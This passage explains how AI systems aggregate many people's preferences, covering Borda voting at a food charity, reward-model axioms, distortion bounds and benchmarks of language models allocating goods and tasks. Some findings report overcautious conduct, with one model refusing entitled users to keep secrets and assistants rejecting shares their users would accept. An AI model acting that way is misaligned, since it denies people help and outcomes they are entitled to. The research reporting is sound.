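Separate models also let participants see where they disagreed. Employees discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time, but reconsidered when the volunteers' models showed that many did not. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff put less weight on poverty and access to food than she did.

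### The test on past donations

The system showed a dispatcher the twelve recipients with the most points, along with each group's average ranking of them, and the dispatcher made the final decision. The twelve often included no group's first choice. This is typical of the Borda rule, which favours broadly acceptable options. Seven participants asked to see the groups' first choices as well.

Lee and colleagues tested the system by replaying 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and comparing its top recommendations with what dispatchers had done. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

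| | Dispatchers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without making trips longer. Choosing recipients at random would have spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured recipients in greater need.

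These results come from a simulation that checked only whether a recipient handled that type of donation and was open for long enough, whereas the dispatchers had to find recipients who would accept the food. The test also doesn't show how much the voting contributed, because the researchers did not compare their system with a formula that simply favours recipients who have waited a long time. Almost any such formula would probably have spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers did. The researchers planned to deploy their system in the field next, to study how people respond to it over time.

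### The people who eat the food

The recipient organisations' clients had no models and no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, so they would have found it hard to judge the effects on volunteers and donors. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. The researchers relied on staff at recipient organisations to represent clients' interests, and said they would try to include clients in the next version.

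Clients' lack of experience with deliveries is a good reason to give them little say over travel times, but a weaker reason to exclude them from deciding how much poverty or poor access to food should count, since they know more about both than most of the voters. The participants were also unlike the people they were deciding for. They had volunteered in response to an email to the charity's contacts, and all but one were white. Among the 16 who answered a demographic survey, the median household income was $62,500, compared with about $41,000 in the neighbourhoods that recipients served. A voting rule cannot correct for this, because it only combines the preferences it is given.

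### Why Borda suits predicted rankings

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it is simple and partly because earlier work by Anson Kahng and others had shown that it is robust to errors in predicted rankings. Procaccia describes such errors using the *Mallows model*, in which the probability of a predicted ranking falls by a constant factor for each pair of options in the wrong order. If the factor is one half, a ranking with one reversed pair is half as likely as the correct ranking, and one with two reversed pairs is a quarter as likely.

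With three options, the model then predicts a person's whole ranking correctly 38 per cent of the time. On average, the person's true first choice receives 1.43 points instead of 2, the second choice receives 1, and the last receives 0.57 instead of 0. The errors shrink all the gaps between scores by the same proportion, so they don't change the order of the expected totals. If there are enough models and their errors are independent, the actual totals will be close to the expected ones.

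Majority comparisons are less robust to prediction errors. Suppose 52 people in 100 rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while the other 48 rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The shelter wins both of its majority comparisons by 52 to 48. But with the same prediction errors, only about 46 of the 100 models would put the shelter above the pantry. A small error can reverse the two for the 52 people, who rank them next to each other, but it takes a larger error to reverse them for the 48, who rank them first and last. The shelter therefore loses more votes than it gains. The errors change the winner under Copeland, while Borda puts the pantry first with or without them.

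With more options, the guarantee for Borda is less complete. Procaccia states informally that two options are unlikely to change places in the ranking if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. At 412 Food Rescue, three employees held 46 per cent of the vote, so the errors of the 23 models would average out only about as well as those of 12 equally weighted models.

Adding voters doesn't help if every model makes the same mistake, for example because the data leave out something that matters. One employee pointed out that people at a certain organisation love peaches and make peach pies, which is information the computer would never have. For reasons like this, most participants wanted a human dispatcher to have the final say.

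### One score for everyone

When developers pool the answers, they usually fit the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option x a score r(x) and assumes that people prefer x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of two means 88 per cent. The developers choose the scores that make the collected answers most probable. If people disagree, the model treats their answers as noisy judgments from a single source.

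Suppose every pair of options is compared equally often and the fit can give each option any score. Halpern and colleagues explain why the scores then produce the Borda ranking:

1. Raising an option's score makes the answers more probable as long as the option's actual win rates add up to more than the predicted ones. At the best fit, the two totals must therefore be equal for every option.
2. If we also count a 50 per cent result for each option against itself, every option faces the same list of opponents. An option's predicted average win rate then depends only on its own score, and rises with it.
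3. The predicted average equals the actual average, so an option with a higher actual average must have a higher score.
4. An option's actual average win rate gives the same order as its Borda total, because Borda awards one point for every option that a user ranks lower.

Ernst Zermelo had already found the equality in the first step by 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

The fitted model matches each option's average support across comparisons but can get individual comparisons wrong. For the 100 people who rank the shelter, pantry and school, the fitted scores are about 0.66 for the pantry, 0 for the shelter and −0.85 for the school. The model therefore predicts that 66 per cent of people prefer the pantry to the shelter and 82 per cent prefer it to the school. The actual figures are 48 and 100 per cent, which also average 74 per cent. Fitting the model only to the majority's answer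 in each comparison would follow Copeland and put the shelter first.

Halpern and colleagues describe designs between one score and a model for every person. Developers can group people by their answers or demographics and train a reward model for each group. They can also train a small set of reward models that together reproduce how people split on each comparison. Either approach preserves some disagreement, but developers still need a rule for combining the models when only one recipient can have the food.

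### When the score contradicts everyone

A useful reward model has to score options that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from the options' features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the score is a weighted sum of features, the best-fitting model can rank one option above another even though every user prefers the second. This violates one of the most basic guarantees of a voting rule.

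For example, suppose two users care only about a recipient's need and a third cares only about how close the recipient is. They compare every pair among four pantries. The last column shows the best Bradley–Terry fit when the score must be a weighted sum of need and closeness.

| Pantry | Need | Closeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Ash | 2 | 4 | −0.23 |
| Elm | 1 | 9 | −0.62 |
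| Oak | 1.1 | 9.5 | −0.66 |

All three users prefer Oak to Elm because Oak is both needier and closer, but Oak's score is lower. In the fit, need has a small positive weight and closeness has a negative one, although none of the users objects to closeness.

This happens because the two users who care about need mostly choose pantries that are also much further away. When they choose Ash over Elm, for example, need differs by one point and closeness by five, so penalising closeness easily accounts for the choice. A much larger weight on need would also account for it, but would predict that Fir almost always wins, and the third user never chooses Fir. Oak and Elm are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order hardly affects the overall fit.

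Voting with individual models avoids the problem. Each user's model ranks Oak above Elm, so Oak gets more Borda points from every user, whatever their voting weights. The guarantee covers only the models' rankings, so if one user's model wrongly ranks Elm above Oak, the vote may do the same even though every user prefers Oak. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would also rank Oak above Elm, because it follows the Borda ranking.

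Ranking every option with every person's model is practical for a food charity such as 412 Food Rescue, where the system took about five seconds per donation. It is much less practical for a language model, which can produce an almost unlimited number of outputs. This helps explain why researchers have tried to repair the single score.

Ge and colleagues' 2024 fix fills the ranking one place at a time. It considers options in Copeland order and accepts one only if some weighted sum of features could put it in that place without contradicting a unanimous preference. For the pantries, this gives Fir, Ash, Oak, Elm, the same ranking as a score based on need alone. This ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, but the third user has no influence on it.

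Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure can still occur with a more flexible score, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a small neural network. They argue that it matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, because large groups of people rarely agree unanimously. With a few principles, one output could be worse than another by every principle and still get a higher score.

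Hollender and Kraiczy also examine whether better data would help. A linear score never contradicts a unanimous preference if the differences between the compared options all have the same length and point evenly in all directions. Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences, which alone puts Oak back above Elm in the pantry example. To cover all directions evenly, they may need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones.

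Even with such data, the score can disagree with a consistent majority ranking, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51 per cent of users cared only about need and 49 per cent only about closeness, following the majority on every pair would mean ignoring closeness completely. A small change in those percentages would mean ignoring need instead.

### What it costs to enforce agreement

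Sometimes no linear score can match a preference that all users share. Suppose three pantries differ only in size, with 0, 100 and 200 clients, and everyone prefers the middle one. A linear score can only rise, fall or stay constant as size increases, so it can never rank the middle pantry above both others.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each option's score. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but never drops a unanimous preference. In the example, the middle pantry needs a correction of slightly more than one point if the score rises by one point per hundred clients. The total correction measures how far users' preferences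 are from anything the features can express. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the number of options, unless developers accept smaller gaps between scores.

These corrections can't be used for a new option, because nobody has calculated one for it. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also give a method that penalises the linear part of the score for each comparison it gets wrong, so that developers can use that part alone. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each case, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model.

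| Share of preferences that the linear score reversed | New method | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Other majority preferences | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| All of these | 1.39% | 17.51% |

The failure therefore occurs in practice, though on these data the ordinary fit reversed only about one unanimous preference in 45. Most of the improvement comes from majority preferences, and following them is as much a choice of voting rule as a correction of errors. The researchers also computed the percentages on the same preferences they used to fit the scores. With 768 features and 2,000 statements, a score can fit those preferences closely, but it might do less well on new statements.

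### How much welfare a pooled score can lose

A score that respects unanimous preferences can still lead to an option with low total utility, because comparisons contain little information about how strongly people care. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility achieved. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and answers follow the formula from the earlier two-population example, so a larger β means more reliable answers.

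| Rule | Distortion when β is large |
|---|---|
| Borda, and so an unrestricted reward model | At least about β, and at most a constant times β² |
| Maximal lottery | About β/2 |
| Any rule, if each user answers one question | At least about β/2 |

The lower limit applies to all rules because different populations can give the same answers. Suppose there are 100 options and β is 5. One option is worth 1 to a tenth of the users and nothing to the rest. Each of the other 99 is worth 0.044 to the remaining nine tenths and nothing to the first tenth. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, so no rule can identify the special option. A rule will nearly always choose one of the other 99, whose average utility is about 0.04, compared with 0.1 for the special option. The loss is a factor of about 2.5, or β/2.

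As in the earlier example, the intense minority's answers are already almost certain. Near indifference, the probability of choosing an option shifts by β/4 per unit of utility, but a difference of a full unit shifts it by only about one half. Per unit of utility, weak preferences therefore count about β/2 times as much as the strongest ones.

Oddly, more reliable answers therefore make the worst case worse, because people whose answers never vary reveal nothing about how much they care. If answers are perfectly reliable, the distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options, even for rules that use lotteries.

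The difference between the two rules becomes much larger when developers limit how far training may move a language model from its original behaviour, as they usually do. The outcome then depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of a pooled reward model can grow exponentially with β under this limit. If the two outputs in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even when β is fixed. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps its distortion at about β/2 in all these cases.

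These are worst cases across all possible populations, so they don't measure how much a typical system loses. They are still a reason to prefer maximal lotteries when developers know little about their users and care about average utility. For a charity placing hundreds of donations, the randomness would also partly average out.

A system can avoid the limit of β/2 if it asks each person enough questions to estimate how strongly they care. The learned models at 412 Food Rescue contained rough estimates of this, based on dozens of answers per participant, but the Borda rule used only each model's ranking of the recipients. The researchers therefore didn't have to assume that participants who answered more consistently cared more. The drawback was that a participant who thought one recipient's need far exceeded all the others' could only rank that recipient first.

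## Language models that decide the allocation themselves

The people who designed 412 Food Rescue's system knew it used the Borda rule because they had chosen it. A company can skip that decision by giving everyone's preferences to a language model and asking for a fair allocation. The model will nearly always produce an allocation, which implies some weighting of one person's gain against another's loss.

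### When nobody names a rule

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested which view recent models take. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In each case two users had to share one of five options, and both had rated every option from 0 to 10. Du used 600 invented cases in which the sum and the minimum favour different options, such as this one:

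| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Maximizing the sum of the two users' ratings gives option C, which the second user loves and the first dislikes. Maximizing the lower of the two ratings gives option D, which both users rate at 4. When the users told the models to choose a reasonable method themselves, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

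Du also built 600 cases from real people's film ratings. The next table shows how often each model's recommendation matched the sum. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the minimum.

| | Invented ratings, method not mentioned | Invented ratings, method left to the model | Film ratings, method not mentioned | Film ratings, method left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
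| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

None of the three models follows a single rule. GPT looked almost purely utilitarian on the invented ratings but split fairly evenly on the film ratings. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. Even a choice that matches the minimum rule is weak evidence of how a model reasons. In the example above, D also has the highest product, by 16 to 9, so Claude may have been following either rule or neither.

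The models can apply both rules. When Du named the rule, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, which seems to be an improvement on older models. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) gave models the exact procedure for combining a group's ratings, but their success still depended on the group's complexity and how the prompt presented the ratings. A designer can therefore get a current model to apply a particular rule by naming it, at least with two users and five options.

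If the designer says nothing about the method, the users may never learn there was a choice. When the prompt didn't mention it, the models went straight to a single recommendation in 93 to 98 per cent of the conflicting cases. When the users said they wanted to settle the trade-off themselves, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which to use. The models differed in when they asked. When the two users had different favourites but the same option was best by both the sum and the minimum, GPT still held back from recommending it 99 per cent of the time, and Claude only 35 per cent.

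### Dividing several items

Cookson and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to divide items "fairly" among several people, without defining "fairly". A typical problem had 15 items and five people.

| | Share of the highest possible total value | EF1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Allocation with the highest product | 86% | 100% |

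To calculate the EF1 score, the researchers took each pair of people, removed the most valuable item from the second person's share, and divided the value of the first person's share by the value of what was left, using the first person's values for both. The score is the lowest of these ratios, capped at 100 per cent. A score of 35 per cent means that someone valued their own share at about a third of another person's, even after the removal. The models gained 6 to 8 percentage points of total value over the product rule, but usually left at least one person with a share they valued far less than someone else's.

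The conflict is unusually strong in these invented cases because people's values can add up to different totals. One person can report more than twice as much value for the same items as another, so raising the sum means neglecting whoever reports low numbers. The models scored much better on EF1 in real cases from Spliddit, where everyone divides 1,000 points among the items. Equal totals can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also did worse on invented cases with equal totals.

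Changing the story around the items hardly mattered, and dividing heirlooms among siblings gave about the same results as dividing machines among teams. Stating the goal differently had more effect. When the researchers defined EF1 and asked for an allocation that was fair by that definition, all three models' scores rose, but they still fell as people's totals grew further apart. The researchers then removed every mention of fairness, people and goods, and posed the same condition as a pure mathematics problem. GPT's and Gemini's scores stopped falling, while Claude still favoured total value. The word "fair" seems to have led GPT and Gemini to apply ideas that conflicted with the definition they were given.

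Newer models have replaced all three. The researchers also told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, which is a severe handicap because checking EF1 for five people requires comparing 20 ordered pairs of shares. The scores are therefore better evidence of how models perform without written reasoning than of what a current model could do.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested the same generation of models, plus Llama 3 70B, on ten small problems that people had already answered in a 2007 study. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The comparison adds a criterion, *equitability*, under which everyone's value for their own share should be as nearly equal as possible. In one of the paper's illustrations, Ana values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

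| Ana gets | Ben gets | Values | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Perfect equality |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Highest minimum |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | Highest sum |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | No envy |

People often favoured the most equal division, which the models rarely produced unless it was also envy-free. Claude's answers were envy-free 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people, largely because Claude tended to give each person one favourite item and leave the rest unallocated. Cookson and colleagues' test did not allow this, because every item had to go to someone. That difference may partly explain why the same model appears to ignore envy in one study and take it into account in the other.

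The human answers are not necessarily better. In the illustration, perfect equality means discarding item 2, and both Ana and Ben would prefer the second row of the table. When money was available to even out the shares, the models were wasteful in a different way, because only GPT-4o made much use of it.

When Hosseini and Khanna asked models to pick the fairest division from a menu, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal ones, which they had hardly ever produced themselves. A model that produces its own division has to search for one instead of just comparing the options it is given, and even six items can be divided among three people in 729 ways. A model's own allocation may therefore reflect what it managed to find rather than what it would pick if it could see the alternatives.

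### Handing out tasks over time

Schedulers make a long series of allocations and can correct an early imbalance later. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, simulated this kind of allocation with 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each model assigned tasks one at a time to 12 recipients, smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks came in 63 sequences of 50 mathematics problems or factual questions, grouped so that the same recipients did well throughout a sequence. If a recipient failed a task, the allocator could give it to another.

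The score is equality multiplied by efficiency. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index (which runs from 0 to 1) of how many tasks each recipient got. Efficiency is the number of successes divided by their cost, which depends on how much text the recipients wrote. The table compares the best and worst models with three procedures that allocate tasks without a language model.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
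|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Recipients with the best record | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| A recipient drawn at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Only five of the 20 models beat random assignment, and none beat either of the other two procedures. No model's efficiency reached 70, while simply favouring recipients with a good record achieved 122. The researchers describe most of the models as strongly utilitarian, but a competent utilitarian would have done much better. Many of the models therefore produced unequal allocations without being especially efficient.

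Part of the reason is that some models relied too much on initial ratings of each recipient's general ability, which the researchers supplied. Several of the models that rank highest as chatbots kept following these ratings even when results contradicted them. The models also received only the last three rounds of history, whereas the simple procedures kept a full record. The comparison might have come out differently if the prompt had included a running count of everyone's tasks.

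Opposite policies can get similar scores. Giving nearly everyone the same number of tasks scores 36, and concentrating the tasks on a few recipients scores 31. Multiplying efficiency by equality also sets the trade-off between them, just as the product rule sets one between users, and another reasonable formula could rank the models differently.

The number of tasks is also a doubtful measure of anyone's welfare. An extra task helps a freelancer who needs the income but harms an overloaded employee. In this test, the recipients had no stake in the work, and failed tasks counted as much towards their welfare as completed ones. The recipients also stated no preferences, so the benchmark measures how models balance output against an equal spread of work, which is only part of what an allocator for real people has to do.

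Shi and colleagues' results on how easily allocations shift are more worrying. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of explanation lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for inequality raised its equality score by 0.23 and cut its efficiency by about 18 points. Designers can use this sensitivity to steer a model, but an engineer who shortens a model's answers to save money could also unintentionally change who gets the work.

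### Models as recipients

An assistant may also have to judge a share on a user's behalf, for example when several teams' assistants negotiate over GPUs. Han and colleagues compared models in this role with 150 people who had answered the same questions. In each question, four pirates divided ten items of treasure. Respondents saw what the items were worth to one pirate and said whether that pirate's share was acceptable or they wanted to swap. The main comparison covered seven models, the newest being GPT-5.6 Terra.

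The models were stricter than people. One comparison used shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker tests, including the maximin share. People accepted 80 per cent of these when they saw only their own share and 86 per cent when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33 per cent when it saw only its own share and 19 per cent when it saw everyone's, because it could then find one that it preferred. But most models accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did.

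Every model accepted more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would leave neither side worse off, while people accepted fewer than half. Some people also accepted swaps that left them worse off but helped another pirate, which most of the models never did.

The models therefore appear to judge allocations by total welfare when they allocate and by envy when they receive. The difference may come from the question they are asked. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the question largely determined which criterion they used. When the models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they saw every share and how the other pirates valued them, and had to say whether their own was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy. When the researchers offered them a swap, they mostly considered their own gain,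 except when the allocation was envy-free.

Difficulty is another likely cause. A recipient can check for envy by comparing one share with three others, but an allocator has to avoid envy for everyone at once, and moving a single item can remove one person's envy while creating another's. Raising the total is much easier, because the allocator can take each item separately and give it to whoever values it most. Cookson and colleagues found some evidence of this shortcut, as Claude and Gemini achieved slightly higher totals when the prompt listed everyone's values for an item side by side. The menu experiment also suggests that difficulty matters, since two models chose more equal divisions when they no longer had to construct them.

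Some of the contrast may also come from the studies' use of different models and cases. A direct test would have one model divide a set of items and then judge each share from the recipient's position. If the model rejected its own allocations, they would be a poor guide to its judgments of fairness.

An assistant that strictly insists on an envy-free allocation may refuse a share that its user would have been glad to accept, since envy is often unavoidable with indivisible items. If every team's assistant does the same, the negotiation fails. Han and colleagues also trained two smaller models on the human answers. One of them improved mainly by copying the most common answer, so it no longer reflected the disagreement between people, which an assistant would need to take into account.

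### Following a stated rule

Organisations often avoid the choice between sum and minimum by deciding whose instructions come first. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on rules of this kind. In the first task, the assistant has to follow the more senior user when instructions conflict and carry out every instruction that remains valid. For example, a chief executive might tell it to halt the development of a new model while an engineer tells it to continue. In the second, it has to keep confidential data, such as salaries, from users who are not allowed to see it. In the third, it has to find a meeting time that suits every required participant, asking for their availability where necessary.

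| | Choosing the right instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Scheduling the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.0 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 32.2 |

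The newer models are far better than Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, at working out whose instruction takes priority, but they still make more mistakes when users disagree than when they agree. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94 per cent of instructions correctly when they were compatible and 87 per cent when they conflicted. It kept secrets almost perfectly, partly because it turned away people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its secrecy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 by the tenth.

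Scheduling was the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases. It succeeded 85 per cent of the time when participants stated their full availability at once and 75 per cent when they revealed only part of it. Some weaker models announced a time before they had heard from everyone. No aggregation rule would fix this, because the model decides without some participants' preferences.

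Yang and colleagues say their benchmark tests whether models follow explicit policies, and they leave general preference aggregation to later work. In the first task, the ideal assistant always sides with the most senior user who has a view, which makes that user a dictator in Arrow's sense. In the third, people say when they are free but not which times they prefer, so any time that everyone can attend counts as a success. A high score shows that a model can keep track of several people and respect a ranking among them, which an allocator needs, but it doesn't show how the model would weigh two users of equal standing.

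Models can also receive a rule that does weigh people equally. In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote on which public projects to fund from a fixed budget. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) tested three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 70B, NVIDIA's version of it and Qwen 2.5 72B) on 24 such votes. Each vote had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters recruited online and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The researchers told the models to maximise the total number of approvals.

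One of the prompts instructed the model to follow a standard procedure: at each step, fund the project with the most approvals per dollar that still fits the budget. This is quick but can miss the highest possible approval total. Suppose the budget is $500,000, a reading room costs $100,000 and has 20 approvals, and a park costs $500,000 and has 70. The procedure funds the reading room first because it has more approvals per dollar, and the park no longer fits. The loss is limited, though, because adding one more project to the selection, ignoring the budget, is always enough to match the best total possible within the budget.

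The models received the votes as numbers or as sentences that GPT-4o had written from those numbers, or they received no votes and had to guess from the voters' age, sex and education. They sometimes did better without the numbers than with them. The sentences could contain no more information about the votes than the numbers did, so the most likely reason is that these models handled long lists of figures badly. An ordinary program would apply the procedure without error, so a language model is worth using here only when people express their wishes in text.

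### Letting an explicit rule choose

This suggests dividing the work, with the language model interpreting or proposing and a rule that everyone can inspect making the choice. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, built such a system for programmes that repeatedly allocate limited resources, for example in public health. A health worker writes a request such as "prioritise low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". The system then works in three steps:

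1. A language model writes many candidate formulas for how much each person's benefit should count. One might give a point for low income and a point for old age, so that someone with both counts double.
2. A separate component scores every formula on each part of the request, for example by simulating who would receive help.
3. A welfare function that the user has selected, such as the sum or the minimum of those scores, picks the formula.

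For example, suppose one formula raises benefits by 30 per cent for low-income people and 2 per cent for older people, a second by 15 and 14 per cent, and a third by 12 and 10 per cent. Maximising the sum selects the first formula, and maximising the minimum selects the second. Neither rule selects the third, because the second is better for both groups. In an earlier system, the language model also made this final choice, and Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes chose formulas like the third and sometimes strongly favoured one group for no stated reason.

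The explicit step can also guard against side effects. In one example, a formula that favoured low-income people reduced benefits for highly educated people, which the request had not mentioned. A user can add "do not change the distribution by education" as another objective, and the welfare function will weigh it with the rest. However, the "voters" in this design are the parts of the request, not the people who need help, and a group that the health worker forgets to mention has no protection.

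*Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a system that recommends restaurants to groups. Six explicit rules, including the sum, the minimum and taking turns, each select a restaurant. A small language model, trained on an earlier survey of how people judged such recommendations, then predicts how fair, satisfying and agreeable each selection would seem, and the system recommends the one with the highest average.

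In one study, 284 participants rated the fairness of choices made for imaginary groups they did not belong to, on a scale from −3 to 3. The system's choices averaged 0.82, compared with 0.61 for taking turns and 0.51 for the sum. The overall difference in fairness between the methods was not statistically significant. The system's advantage was clearer when a group was split into two opposed camps, where it scored higher than the sum on both fairness and agreement.

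This design guarantees that some recognised rule supports every recommendation. But switching between six rules is itself a seventh rule, which may not have the properties of the other six. Under the sum, for instance, a user who joins the group and rates the options honestly can never cause a result they like less. They can, however, if their arrival makes the group look divided and the system switches rules in response.

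Cookson and colleagues suggest a more limited role, in which the model corrects the description of the problem before a conventional algorithm solves it. Most methods for dividing items assume additive values, meaning that a set of items is worth the sum of their separate values, but a language model could detect from the descriptions that two items are useful only together. It could also detect that someone has probably mistyped a value. A designer would still want the user to confirm such corrections, because changing the inputs can change the allocation, just as choosing the rule can.

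### Testing a whole system

Many systems will not separate these steps, and outsiders may be unable to see inside them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the entire AI system as one social choice function, which takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer and returns an outcome. Testers can then count how often the system violates a given condition, without knowing how it works. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

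*Participation* requires that stating your preferences never leaves you with an outcome you like less than the one you would have got by staying silent. To test the cluster's scheduler for this, one could run it with and without Service's preferences, check which schedule is better for Service, and repeat this for many requests and every team.

*Pareto efficiency* is hard to check because nobody can list every possible output of a language model. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the system's answer with the one it gives when it receives no preferences. If somebody prefers the answer given without preferences and nobody prefers the other, collecting preferences has made things worse. *Anonymity*, which requires the system to treat a preference the same way whoever states it, is less informative, because a system can pass by ignoring everybody and fail by rightly giving more weight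 to the people most affected.

A series of decisions can also be unfair even if each one is fair on its own. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school leavers find degree courses. Leaving a university out of one answer may be reasonable, but leaving it out of every answer would be unfair if it offers suitable courses. This unfairness can only be detected by looking at many answers together.

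Random variation complicates these tests. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its recommendation in a fifth of Du's identical reruns, so Service might do better by chance when its preferences are left out. Testers would need to run the system several times with the same inputs, measure how often a team's result improves by chance, and count only improvements beyond that rate as evidence of a violation.

They would also need to know which of two outcomes each person prefers. Bachmann and colleagues expect people to supply something much simpler than a full ranking, such as a few comparisons or a written description, from which another model would infer their other preferences. Some apparent violations would then be that model's mistakes about what people want.

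## Do people have complete and stable preferences to report?

A model that infers what someone wants can be right or wrong only if that person has definite preferences. Most aggregation rules assume that everyone does, that these preferences are complete, consistent and stable, and that the system collecting them did not create them. These assumptions are often false of real people, and the effect on the collective decision depends on which one fails.

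### Options that nobody has compared

Some options are hard to compare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither and still not be indifferent. If one option came with an extra $100, someone who was indifferent would choose it, but someone who couldn't compare the two would still be unable to decide.

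More often, people could compare the options but don't finish doing so. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 people who do paid online tasks to rank 50 such tasks, starting from a random order. The minimum number of moves needed to fully sort a random list of 50 is about 39 on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from their starting order. Most people had moved their favourites to the top and left the middle of the list largely alone. The problem was less severe, but still present, when the stakes were higher. Teams of MBA students ranked 31 projects, knowing that they would spend a semester on one of them, and also left their lists partly unsorted.

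A rule that expects complete rankings treats the unsorted part of a user's list as real preferences. Suppose everyone moves five favourites to the top and leaves the other 45 tasks in their original order. Under the Borda rule, a user's first choice gets only 4 points more than their fifth, but the first unsorted task gets 44 points more than the last. If each user starts from a different random order, the differences between unsorted tasks mostly cancel out in a large group. If everyone starts from the same alphabetical list, tasks near the beginning get a large advantage that nobody intended.

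Incomplete rankings affect procedures less when they work down from the top of each person's list. When Rusak and colleagues simulated random serial dictatorship in random groups of 50, more than 90 per cent of people received one of the top 15 tasks on their own list, where they had done most of their sorting.

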